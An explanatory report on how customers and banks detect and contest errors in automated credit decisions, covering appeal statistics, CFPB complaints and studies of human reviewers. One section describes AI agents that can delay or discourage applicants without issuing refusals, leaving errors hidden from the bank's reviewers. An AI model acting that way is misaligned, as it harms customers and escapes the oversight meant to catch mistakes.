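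A customer who would have repaid a loan but was rejected for a short credit history cannot see the error, because the letter lists that history correctly. The bank doesn't see it either, since it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because a model learns from past outcomes, or "labels", and the bank has these only for the people it selected for loans.

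The bank soon discovers the opposite mistake, which is underestimating the risk that people it accepts will default. If the model predicts that 8% of 1,000 approved applicants will default and 250 do, the bank can see that something is wrong. Updating the model with the new data will correct this error, but may never correct overestimates of risk for people the bank refused.

Lenders often estimate how refused applicants would have performed by looking at approved borrowers with similar data. This works only if the two groups are also alike in ways the data does not record. An underwriter may have approved some of those borrowers for reasons that are not in the data, such as the photograph of the nearly finished building in Fair4All Finance's example.

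Trial approvals provide better evidence. The bank approves a random selection of applicants it would normally refuse and waits to see who repays. Fair4All Finance's figures are £100 earned on a good loan and £400 lost on a bad one, so 200 trial loans break even if 40 borrowers default. If 20 default, the bank earns £10,000 and learns it has been turning away good customers, whereas a £10,000 loss from 60 defaults would show that the refusals made commercial sense.

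In an experiment reported in *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2010) had a South African lender reconsider a random selection of applicants it had narrowly rejected. They found some evidence that the additional loans were profitable for the lender, and the borrowers were better off on average.

Trials also harm borrowers who default, leaving them with debts and a damaged credit record. EU lenders may lend only to customers who seem likely to repay, so a trial there would have to stay fairly close to the cut-off and would not show whether people far below it would repay.

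Banks don't need an experiment to learn something about the loans they refused. If a lender assigns borderline cases to underwriters at random and one approves more than another, the additional loans show how some of the stricter underwriter's refusals might have turned out. A credit bureau may also have records showing whether refused applicants repaid a similar loan elsewhere. But those records cover only people another lender accepted, and a higher interest rate there may itself have caused some of the defaults.

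### What only a comparison would show

Discrimination, such as the pattern Massachusetts alleged at the student lender Earnest, can also be invisible in a single case. The bank may not be able to compare groups of applicants either. Outside mortgage lending, US rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about their race, so a lender that wants to compare approval rates by race may have to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses.

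A worse price is also hard to recognise without knowing what others pay. Suppose a wrong score leads a lender to offer $10,000 over three years at 14% interest when the correct score would have meant 9%. The customer would pay about $24 more a month, or roughly $860 in all, but may be relieved to be approved. In the US, a lender can send every applicant their credit score instead of the notice about a higher rate. EU lenders must tell customers when automated processing has personalised an offer, but this does not tell them which rate they should have received.

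Explanations rarely deal well with the price of a loan. Barocas and colleagues point out that most methods treat a credit decision as a yes or no. A borrower who learns how to qualify for a loan may not realise that following the advice leads to an expensive one, and that a cheaper loan would require different changes.

Someone who never receives an offer has even less evidence of an error. Banks use software to select existing customers for a higher credit limit or a cheaper loan, and US credit bureaus sell lenders lists of people who meet chosen criteria. A person left out by mistake has not applied for anything and receives no refusal notice.

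Customers also get no warning when a loan is wrongly approved. If the software left out a customer's rent, for example, the loan agreement will not show it. The customer may discover the problem months later, when they miss a payment, and even then may blame themselves.

### When an AI agent takes many small steps

The laws on notices mostly assume that someone applies and the bank decides. An AI agent is software that carries out a task in several steps, choosing each step itself. A bank that uses one to handle applications or check suspicious payments may issue few formal refusals, because the agent can delay or discourage customers without refusing anything.

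When the agent asks an applicant for another payslip, the applicant at least sees the request. Under US rules, a lender can respond to an incomplete application with a notice that lists the missing information and sets a deadline. If the applicant does not reply in time, the lender need not send anything more. The notice does not have to explain why this applicant must supply a document that others did not have to.

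A customer whose payment is held may learn less. EU payment law requires a bank that refuses a payment to tell the customer and, if possible, to give the reasons and explain how to correct factual mistakes. But a short delay does not necessarily count as a refusal, and anti-money-laundering laws can forbid the bank to explain its suspicion, so the customer may know only that the payment has not arrived.

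If the agent lowers one customer's credit card limit, US law generally treats this as adverse action and requires a notice with reasons, except in some cases, such as when the account is in default. The customer usually receives no notice if the agent puts an application at the back of the queue, sends no reminder about a deadline or fails to mention a cheaper loan.

Holding someone's rent payment for a week might be significant enough to trigger the GDPR's right to human intervention, but one request for a payslip probably would not be, even if a series of such requests makes the applicant give up. A customer could argue from the SCHUFA judgment that an early step is itself the decision if it largely settles the outcome, but would first have to know which step that was.

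Such errors can also be missing from the bank's own figures. Suppose a fault makes an agent ask 1,000 applicants for a document they have already sent, and 200 of them give up. The bank records 200 incomplete applications and no additional refusals, so a reviewer who samples only refusals will find none of these cases.

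## How many customers contest, and how many of them win?

Sociologists of law treat a complaint as the last step in a process that many injured people never complete. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, called the steps naming, blaming and claiming. People name an injury when they recognise that something has harmed them, blame when they hold someone else responsible, and claim when they ask that person or organisation for a remedy.

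The applicant with a score of 478 could drop out at any of these steps. They might accept the refusal as a normal part of applying for credit, or blame their own late payments. Even after finding another person's credit searches in the report, they might decide a dispute would take too long. In each case the lender's records would show a refusal and no complaint, as they would if the refusal had been correct.

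A survey can find people who noticed a problem and did nothing about it, but not those who never noticed, as Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981) pointed out in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*. A contest rate is easier to calculate, because it requires only the numbers of refusals and of complaints about them, but few organisations publish both.

### Nobody seems to count requests under the GDPR

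The most direct measure of how many European bank customers contest automated decisions would be the number of requests for human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR. No bank, credit bureau or data protection authority appears to have published such a count, although the article has applied since 2018. Banks have to answer each request, so they could easily count them, but the GDPR does not require them to publish the total.

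Outsiders cannot judge whether the safeguard works without knowing how many customers contest decisions and how many of them win. Suppose a bank refuses 50,000 applications in a year and receives 20 requests for review. Its customers may have thought the refusals were fair, or they may have overlooked the paragraph about their rights. An authority that knew the number of requests could at least ask the bank which explanation was right and compare the number with those at other banks.

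The nearest figure is for people asking to see their data, which is a different right from contesting a decision. *Automated Credit Scoring Under Scrutiny in Europe*, from datenschutz notizen, reports that the Austrian privacy organisation noyb coordinated access requests by 2,440 people as part of its work on credit scoring. These people also had an organisation's help, so the figure is weak evidence of how many refused customers would ask for a review on their own.

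### Refused business loans in Britain

Better figures exist for small businesses. In 2011 the largest British banks set up an appeals process for firms with a turnover of up to £25 million, and appointed Professor Russel Griggs to monitor it and publish annual reports.

In the year to March 2013, firms made 735,000 applications for credit and the banks declined 102,900 of them, according to RBS's *Bank lending returns to normal says independent appeals reviewer* (2013). Firms appealed against 3,311 of these refusals, or 3.2%. The banks overturned 1,297 refusals, which is 39% of those appealed and 1.3% of the total.

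Many firms did not appeal because they did not know they could. A survey in early 2013 found that only 13% of small and medium-sized businesses had heard of the appeals process. If refused firms were as likely to have heard of it as the rest, about 13,400 of them knew they could appeal, and roughly a quarter of those did. Telling customers about a review may therefore matter more than persuading them to use it. RBS said it had written to about a million business customers to explain how to appeal.

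An overturned refusal was not always a mistake. In *Leave to appeal*, Griggs (2013) counted a refusal as overturned if the bank and the firm reached an agreement that satisfied both, even if the firm did not get what it had asked for. In most successful appeals that year, the final deal was very different from the original request. If a firm asked for a £50,000 overdraft and accepted a £20,000 loan secured on a van, its appeal would count as successful, although the bank may have been right to refuse the overdraft.

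The overturn rate fell from 39.5% in the first year to 20.8% in the first nine months of the 2014 financial year, according to City A.M.'s *Banks treat small firms better as fewer loan rejections overturned*. By the year to March 2017 it had risen to 28.7%. Over the six years, firms made almost 19,500 appeals and won 31.4% of them, the trade publication MPA reported.

Griggs attributed much of the fall in the overturn rate to the banks' own "refer" processes, in which staff looked again at an application before declining it and so caught some refusals that would otherwise have been overturned on appeal. But the number of appeals was also rising as more firms heard of the appeals process, from 2,177 in the whole first year to 2,810 in those nine months of 2014. Some of the new appellants may have had weaker cases, which would lower the overturn rate even if the banks' decisions had not improved.

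The smallest of these firms had much in common with consumers. According to RBS, poor credit scores were the main reason for refusing their requests for less than £25,000. BizSpace's *Business funding*, which summarises one of Griggs's reports, adds that lenders often rejected start-ups and small firms automatically because of personal credit scores, sometimes without properly looking at the business plan.

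In other ways, firms are better placed than consumers to appeal. A firm may have an accountant to help with the paperwork, and it can offer security or change its plans. Under NatWest's *How to appeal a business lending decision*, firms can also contest the conditions of an approved loan, such as its length or the security required. A consumer refused a credit card with a £1,000 limit has less at stake and may try another lender. The contest rate for refused consumers could therefore be below 3%, although the clear notice that the Consumer Credit Directive requires in every refusal letter should raise it.

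### Appeals in Ireland and complaints to the British ombudsman

Between 2010 and 2015, Bank of Ireland upheld 130 of 761 internal appeals against refusals of business credit (17%), while another Irish bank, AIB, upheld 366 of just over 1,200 (about 30%), according to O'Donoghue in *Bank of Ireland almost always sticks to its guns*. Bank of Ireland may have made fewer mistakes, or its reviewers may have been more reluctant to admit them.

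Irish firms and farmers can also turn to Credit Review, a state-backed body that examines refusals of credit between €1,000 and €3 million. Noone Casey's *Bank Credit Refusals Overturned* (2012) reports that Credit Review had overturned 35% of refusals by 2012. The Journal (2014) reports that 56% of appeals had succeeded by November 2014, and gov.ie's *The Credit Review Office* now gives a figure of over 50%. Banks do not have to follow Credit Review's recommendations to lend, but they accept about four in five, according to Irish Farmers Journal's *The Credit Review Office*.

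Credit Review, a state body, found in the borrower's favour much more often than the banks did. But it reviewed different cases, and borrowers who take the trouble to approach a state body may have stronger ones. No count of all refusals by Irish banks was found, so the share that customers contested is unknown. It was probably low, since Credit Review received only 44 applications from customers of the two main banks between March and May 2012.

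In one Irish case, a bank refused a farmer a loan of under €50,000 to finish a shed, which the farmer had begun building before arranging the loan. A reviewer reversed the refusal after the farmer supplied additional information, so the first decision may have been correct on the information the bank had at the time.

British consumers who are unhappy with a lender's answer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The service reports that it received 53,600 cases about all financial products between April and June 2026 and upheld 26% of those it resolved, or 30% excluding complaints about car loan commission. It counts a complaint as upheld if the outcome changed in the customer's favour. In the year to March 2026 it received 22,800 complaints about credit cards, down from 60,400 the year before, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*.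 These totals don't show how many customers had been refused credit, or how many had reason to complain.

Many complaints about lending come from customers who got the loan and later contest the approval, arguing that the lender should have refused them. The ombudsman handled 71,685 complaints about irresponsible or unaffordable lending in the year to March 2025, up from 33,221, according to The Intermediary's *Financial Ombudsman Service complaints hit six-year high*.

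Claims firms and other professional representatives bring many of these cases. The Financial Ombudsman Service reported that they brought 4,800 complaints about unaffordable lending between October and December 2025, down from 13,200 in the same months of 2024. Lenders are unlikely to have improved that much within a year, so the fall probably has more to do with how representatives choose cases. Representatives withdrew or abandoned more than a third of their complaints in 2024/25, compared with 19% between April and December 2025.

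### Complaints about American credit bureaus

Americans contest their credit reports on a far larger scale. They can dispute an entry with the credit bureau, and they can also complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company and publishes how the company closed it. Complaints to the CFPB about all financial products rose from about 352,400 in 2019 to 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Of the 2025 complaints, 5.8 million concerned credit reports or other consumer reports.

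The number of people is smaller than the number of complaints, because one person can complain about up to four companies in a single session and can come back later. Nobody knows how many reports contained an error in 2025, so these figures do not yield a contest rate. Consumers send even more disputes directly to the bureaus, which do not publish the results. At TransUnion alone, disputes covered 38 million items in 2021, and the company had 171 workers to respond to them, or about 222,000 items per worker, according to ProPublica (2026).

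Companies closed 40% of complaints about credit and consumer reports in 2025 with "non-monetary relief", such as a corrected entry. For personal loans, they gave relief of any kind in only about 7% of cases. The rate for credit reports varied very widely between bureaus, so the 40% average doesn't show that two in five people who complain about a credit report are right.

ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall sharply in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax's rate did not fall similarly. The quality of the complaints can hardly explain the difference, since consumers often send the same complaint to all three bureaus. When a Texan reported a fraudulent account to all three, only Equifax provided relief.

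Weaker enforcement is a more plausible explanation. In January 2025 Equifax agreed to a binding order from the CFPB to improve how it handles disputes. The agency's new leadership then froze investigations and dropped enforcement actions, including a lawsuit against TransUnion. A consumer advocate told ProPublica that only a lawsuit or a regulator makes the bureaus do any work on complaints. TransUnion attributes the fall to a change in how it handles third-party complaints, saying it now sends those without enough documentation to a different internal channel. Experian said it investigates all legitimate complaints but did not answer questions about the fall.

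Some of the difference may also come from inconsistent labelling. The CFPB found that companies used different definitions of "non-monetary relief", and in 2026 it issued a new manual to standardise them.

A low overturn rate does not show that the original decisions were right. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, found her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit report. Her score fell by about 85 points. She disputed the debt twice with the three credit bureaus and then complained to the CFPB, and all three replied that they had verified it. In the CFPB's data, her complaint is one of the millions that ended without relief. In December 2025 she sent another dispute, with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible for the debt. TransUnion answered with a postcard saying that it did not believe the request came from her. She sued all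 three bureaus in January 2026.

### Mass complaints and AI

The bureaus argue that many of the complaints are illegitimate. They mainly blame credit repair companies, which charge customers to challenge negative entries, including accurate ones. The CFPB now largely agrees, and also blames social media influencers who urge their followers to complain and AI tools that write or submit complaints for people. In a report quoted in WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026), the agency described its system as "overwhelmed by fictitious claims".

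The National Consumer Law Center disagrees, saying the numbers reflect "massive issues" caused by mistakes in credit reports, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*. Both sides could be partly right, since a credit repair company can have customers with real errors as well as customers with real debts. The corrections in the FTC's study suggest that very many Americans could make a valid complaint.

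AI has probably raised the number of complaints, but the CFPB names it as one cause among several and doesn't estimate its share. AI cannot have caused the earlier growth, because complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Complaints have doubled every year since 2023, which could reflect a growing role for AI, but also for the credit repair industry, which can use the same tools.

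The companies have had trouble telling the two kinds of complaint apart. According to the CFPB, they returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected the consumer of fraud, and one national credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of these. Unless that bureau received far more fraudulent complaints than the others, it was applying a much looser test for suspecting fraud.

Some bureaus' software also rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). This was a reasonable way to catch form letters when most people wrote their own complaints. Now two strangers with genuine errors to dispute may send similar sentences because they used the same chatbot, while a credit repair company can have a chatbot word every letter differently. The bureaus send form letters too, and the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and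 consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found some nearly identical replies that a bureau had used more than 1,000 times.

When requests for review become easier to write, each one can become weaker evidence that the bank made an error. Suppose a bank receives 100 requests a year, of which 40 are justified, and each review costs £25. AI then makes requests so easy to write that the bank receives 1,000, of which 120 are justified. The overturn rate falls from 40% to 12%, and the cost of each correction rises from about £63 to £208. Three times as many customers would have an error corrected, including some who could not have written a convincing letter themselves, but a manager who looked only at the overturn rate and the cost per correction might conclude that the reviews had become a waste of money.

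This holds only if reviewers keep reading each request carefully. If they start rejecting requests in bulk because most are baseless, the additional 80 customers gain nothing and the original 40 may lose out too.

### The CFPB makes it harder to complain

On 4 February 2026 the CFPB added notices that consumers must click through before filing a complaint. The notices tell consumers to dispute an error with the credit bureau first and then wait 45 days, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. They also warn that premature complaints get in the way of people who have followed the process. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* says the notices seem to apply only to complaints about credit reports, but the Consumer Federation of America says they appear before every kind of complaint, including mortgage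 complaints.

In June the agency announced further changes. People who create an online account must now verify an email address and a mobile number, and third parties must disclose their involvement. The agency is also considering whether to let the bureaus send back complaints from people who have not disputed the error first.

That last rule would depend on whose records the agency believes. According to the CFPB's 2025 report, about 90% of consumers who complained about an error at a bureau said they had already tried to resolve it there. In recent years Equifax confirmed such an attempt in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian confirmed it at least as often as consumers reported it. So one bureau could answer a person's complaint and another could return it, even if the person's history of disputes was the same.

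The CFPB has also proposed a complaints staff 40% smaller than at the start of 2025, according to WTOP. If complaints fall after these changes, that will not show that credit reports have become more accurate. Regulators would also lose information, because state attorneys general use complaints to spot problems at particular companies early, as the Consumer Federation of America (2026) pointed out.

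### A comparison with health insurance

American health insurers offer the clearest comparison outside banking, because they have to report both denials and appeals. Insurers selling plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, denied 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2024, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Customers appealed against fewer than 263,000 of about 85 million denials, or 0.3%, and insurers reversed 34% of the denials they reconsidered, according to KFF figures quoted by Likelier. About one denial in 950 was therefore reversed on appeal.

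Insurers reversed 44% of the denials that customers appealed in 2023, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*. Customers who lose an appeal can ask for a review by someone outside the insurance company, but only 3% of them did that year.

Denied claims differ from refused loans in that many are for small sums, and a doctor's office can often correct a billing code and resubmit the claim without a formal appeal. Still, the pattern resembles the British one. Hardly anyone contests, and about a third or more of those who do get a better result.

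### Who contests

The CFPB's annual report breaks complaints down by state, age and military service, but not by income, education or language. Georgia had about 4.8 complaints for every 100 residents in 2025, some 22 times the rate in Vermont, which had about 0.2. Georgians may well have more trouble with debt, and errors may be more common there, but not 22 times more common. Much of the gap must come from how readily people complain, how often the same people complain, and whether a company files complaints for them.

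Practical obstacles also affect who complains. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center pointed out in National Mortgage News that many people without broadband at home file complaints from a library. A CFPB limit on the number of complaints from one internet address would stop some credit repair companies but also shut out library users. Verification by mobile phone could also shut out people who often change numbers or share a phone.

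A customer whom several lenders have already turned down may see another refusal as normal, unlike the credit card applicant in Berlin. Someone who reads the bank's language poorly may not get as far as the paragraph about reviews. If these customers are also the ones whose credit records are thin or mixed up with other people's, then the customers the bank misjudges most often will be the least likely to ask for a review.

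### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

After the first year of the British appeals process, a columnist in The Independent noted that about 40% of just over 2,000 appeals had succeeded. The columnist conceded that the sample was small but inferred that banks were still wrongly denying credit to a very large number of small businesses.

That may have been true, but the appeals could not show it, because the firms chose whether to appeal. Suppose three banks each refuse 1,000 applicants. At each bank, 30 applicants contest the refusal, and a reviewer who never makes a mistake overturns 12 of those 30 refusals because the applicants met the bank's lawful criteria. Each bank reports a contest rate of 3% and an overturn rate of 40%, close to the British figures.

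| | Wrong refusals among all 1,000 | Wrong refusals contested | Correct refusals contested | Wrong refusals among the 970 uncontested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 100 | 12 | 18 | 88 (9%) |
| Bank B | 400 | 12 | 18 | 388 (40%) |
| Bank C | 700 | 12 | 18 | 688 (71%) |

At Bank A, wrongly refused applicants often notice the mistake and are six times as likely to contest as other refused applicants, so the overturn rate greatly exaggerates how often the bank is wrong. The columnist's inference would be correct only at Bank B, where rightly and wrongly refused applicants contest at the same rate. At Bank C, wrongly refused applicants are less likely to contest than other refused applicants, perhaps because they cannot see the errors or are used to being refused, so the overturn rate understates how often the bank is wrong.

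The appeals alone are not enough to tell these banks apart. The 30 reviews show only that at least 12 refusals were wrong and at least 18 were right, so the total number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 12 to 982.

Bank A seems the most natural assumption for errors customers can see, such as another person's debt recorded as theirs. Bank C is more plausible for errors they cannot see, such as a model overestimating the risk that recent immigrants pose.

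A change in the contest rate can hint at how uncontested refusals would have fared on appeal. Between the first and second years of the British process, appeals rose by 52%, from 2,177 to 3,311, while the overturn rate fell only from 39.5% to 39.2%. If only the firms with the best cases had appealed in the first year, the additional appeals should have done worse. Apparently, at least another thousand or so of the first year's uncontested refusals were about as likely to be overturned. These figures don't show how the other 97% of refused firms would have fared, many of which may have known that they could not afford the loan.

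Since November 2016, Britain's major banks have had to offer to refer firms they turn down to other lenders under the Bank Referral Scheme. By September 2024 they had referred just under 111,000 firms, which had not necessarily appealed, and just under 5,400 of these had obtained funding, according to HM Treasury's *Bank Referral Scheme* (2025). That is about 5%, far below the success rate of appeals. This figure does not show how many refusals were wrong, because another lender may charge more and accept greater risks, and because a firm with an error in its credit report would still have that error when it applied to the next lender.

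## Does the human reviewer correct the error?

A customer who contests a refusal still has to convince the person who reviews it. That person may lack the evidence or the authority to correct a mistake, or may have both and trust the software anyway. In experiments, some at real lenders, people often departed from automated advice, but doing so improved only some of the decisions.

### What the reviewer has to work with

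At the credit union, the underwriter who reviews a refusal can read the application form, the current account transactions, the credit report, the score and anything the customer has sent since. If a credit bureau calculated the score, the underwriter may know which factors lowered it but not by how many points. Suppose the applicant with a score of 478 proves that four of the nine recent applications belong to someone else. Even if the underwriter believes this, they may not know whether the applicant would still have been refused with only the other five counted.

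*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists what else reviewers need for their oversight to be real. They must know that they may override the software, and their training must include cases it got wrong. When they decide, they must be able to see the model's confidence, what drove its result and its limits. Overriding the software must also not harm their careers, as it can if the bank judges staff by how many cases they close.

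A reviewer who has to close 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. Upholding a refusal may take only a standard letter, but reversing one means checking documents, perhaps calling an employer, and writing down the reasons. Ben Green, quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*, says overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Reviewers also risk more blame for approving a loan that defaults than for upholding a wrong refusal, because the bank can see who approved the loan but usually never finds out that a refusal was wrong. But a reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of new loans has an incentive to overturn refusals.

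### Running the model again or judging afresh

A reviewer can correct the data and run the same model again, which is quick and takes little judgment. For the applicant with 530 points, deleting another person's late payment raises the score to 555, and the system approves the loan. This works only if the corrected data reach the model, so if the lender buys its scores, the credit bureau has to correct its own file first. If the applicant has applied to three other lenders in the meantime, a new credit check will also pick up those searches, which may push the score back below the cut-off.

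The reviewer can instead set the score aside and judge the whole case, using evidence that the model cannot, such as a hospital letter explaining three late payments. Only this kind of review can help a customer whose score is wrong even though their data are accurate, because rerunning the model would produce the same score.

| Error | Can running the model again fix it? | Can a fresh judgment fix it? |
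|---|---|---|
| Another person's debt in the file | Yes, if the corrected score clears the cut-off | Yes, if the customer can prove it |
| A misapplied rule | Only after someone repairs the system | Yes, if the reviewer checks the rule |
| A fault in calculating the score | Only after someone repairs the system | Only if the reviewer relies on other evidence |
| A model that misjudges people like the customer | No | Sometimes, if the bank lets reviewers override the score |
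| Discrimination that appears only across many cases | No | Rarely, and the reviewer may add a bias of their own |

### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that the policies assume, without testing it, that people can do this job, and that the evidence suggests they cannot. A bank's review rests on the same assumption, although banks differ from governments.

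The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of AI-supported decisions with 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken an arithmetic test and played a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well on the test or paid back more.

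About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The fair and unfair AIs had equally little influence on participants' choices. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Of the Commission's own summaries, EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that participants "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one.

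The AI's influence was weak, but it still changed whom the professionals chose. Those without AI favoured women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI, which also led to discrimination against Italians. The professionals ignored much of the advice that would have earned them money, but they did not filter out the bias.

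In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and would not challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A bank reviewer who never learns what became of refused customers also lacks that feedback.

The experiment shows why a reviewer's independence is not enough to correct errors. Suppose customers contest 100 refusals, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer who overturns 20 at random will correct about four errors and reverse about 16 sound refusals. A reviewer who checks the documents might correct 15 errors with the same overturn rate of 20%.

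Research on judges has found similar results. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of studies on judges who receive algorithmic risk scores, reports that judges in one study followed the recommendation 70% of the time. In a laboratory experiment, participants who saw the algorithm's prediction changed their own in only 7% of cases. Some judges did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked, while others did worse.

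### Experiments with loan officers

Two recent field experiments at lenders were more encouraging. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had human evaluators assess loan applications with an algorithm, and varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. Humans and algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

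Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from a small number of cases. The algorithm was usually right, and evaluators made the decisions worse when they disagreed with it too often. They did best when they overrode it because its reasons seemed to contradict each other or did not fit the case. Seeing the reasons made their disagreements more accurate, but not much more frequent. Together, they wrongly rejected fewer qualified applicants without approving significantly more who later defaulted.

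Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, similarly found that evaluators at a large Asian microloan company made significantly better decisions and showed less gender bias when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. A bank that wants its reviewers to find errors should therefore show them the whole file and the reasons for the score.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying a second look at a refusal. It examines a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company let AI make all its lending decisions from 2021, then brought loan officers back in mid-2023. Its AI now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the case at random to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes, makes the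 final decision and writes down the reasons. Officers rarely reject a loan that the AI would approve, but they can approve one that it would reject.

The researchers examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024, and compared the profit on each with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. The officers' terms earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 for the AI's. But in about 43% of cases the officer's changes reduced the loan's value, and the worst changes lost far more than the best ones gained.

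Officers added more value when they recorded information that the AI lacked, such as the explanation for a lawsuit or whether the borrower's family would help. They added less when they came from the same town as the borrower, or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues and needed to catch up. They did worse at the busiest hours and on working days around national holidays, when they were probably tired. Officers who asked again for financial data that the AI had already processed also added less value. Chen and colleagues treat these requests as evidence that an officer distrusted the software, and one officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model".

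In July 2024 the company began to judge officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, additional information helped more, and hometown ties and the pressure to catch up did less damage, but tiredness and distrust of the AI did more damage. Paying reviewers for good decisions may therefore correct their incentives without giving them the time or training to decide well.

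These profit figures assume that if the AI had recommended a refusal, the company would have lent the money to someone else at its average rate. The researchers also could not test whether officers caused more defaults, because the company eventually recovers the principal of almost every loan, partly by contacting borrowers' relatives and business associates to shame the borrowers into paying. A loan can therefore be profitable for this lender even if the borrower could not afford it.

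### Would a reversed refusal be a bad loan?

Letting people reverse the model's refusals could produce bad loans if they predict repayment less well than the model does, and there is strong evidence that they do. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied a large American car lender that randomly assigned about 2 million applications to either its software or its underwriters, which led to about 140,000 loans. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points, or 6.8%, lower.

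The underwriters did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones, partly because of their incentives. Car dealers chose among competing lenders, so an underwriter who offered a low rate was more likely to win the business. The lender had stricter rules for loans above 125% of the car's value, and underwriters made many risky loans just below that limit. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the limit was eight percentage points lower if the software had approved them.

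The underwriters in this study replaced the software completely. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested what happens when people can adjust a model's advice. They worked with Credit2B, which scores business customers for suppliers that let them pay later. Costello sat on the company's advisory board. Half of 428 suppliers received a slider to raise or lower the credit limit that the model recommended. The other half saw only the model's figures.

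Suppliers with the slider ended up with customers who paid more reliably and had better credit scores. The slider made a difference only for private firms with no public accounts or social media presence, about which the model had very little information. Where several suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider won more orders but took on worse credit risks.

For a consumer lender, this suggests that a reviewer is most useful when the model has little data on an applicant, such as one with a short credit history who can prove a steady income. Review is less promising for an applicant with a long and accurate record of missed payments.

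Reversing a decision because the data has been corrected carries no special risk. Once someone else's late payment is removed from the file, the applicant with 555 points is as likely to repay as anyone else with that score. The risk comes from overriding an accurate score. By Fair4All Finance's figures, a lender earns £100 on a good loan and loses £400 on a bad one. If the lender overrode ten accurate scores and three of those customers defaulted, it would lose £500 overall and the three would have debts they could not afford.

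### Why a contested case may be different

None of these experiments measured whether reviewers corrected refusals that customers had contested. The participants were making routine decisions, and nobody had told them that something might be wrong.

An objection can make the reviewer's task much easier by pointing to the error. Someone who monitors 1,000 refusals, ten of which contain a data error, must find those ten before correcting them. When a customer writes "these four credit searches are not mine", the reviewer only has to check that claim. Any new documents the customer sends may also contain the kind of information that helped the officers in China do better than the AI.

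Reviewers may also be more attentive to contested refusals than to routine checks. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less incentive to stay attentive as AI gets better, because their effort rarely changes the result. If 1% of all refusals are wrong but 40% of contested ones are, careful reading will find an error far more often in a review than in a routine check.

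*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which discusses how lenders might respond to a model's uncertain predictions, considers it especially troubling when a person overrides a favourable prediction and refuses the loan. A customer who contests a refusal doesn't face this risk, because the bank has already refused the loan. The reviewer can still discriminate, however, by believing some customers' explanations more readily than others'.

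Other features of a contested case make the task harder. In the experiment reported in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judged each loan application themselves before seeing the AI's advice. A bank's reviewer usually knows from the start that the system refused the loan, which may affect how they read the file. Reversing the refusal also means telling the bank that its system or a colleague was wrong. The customer also chooses the evidence, and someone who sends proof of a pay rise may not mention a new debt. A reviewer who accepts documents without checking them could then approve a loan the customer cannot afford.

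A bank could find out how these effects balance by mixing copies of old files with known errors into the reviewers' work. It could show reviewers the customer's objection in every case but hide the score in half of them. It could then compare how many errors reviewers corrected, and how many sound refusals they reversed, with and without the score.

### How credit bureaus turn an objection into a code

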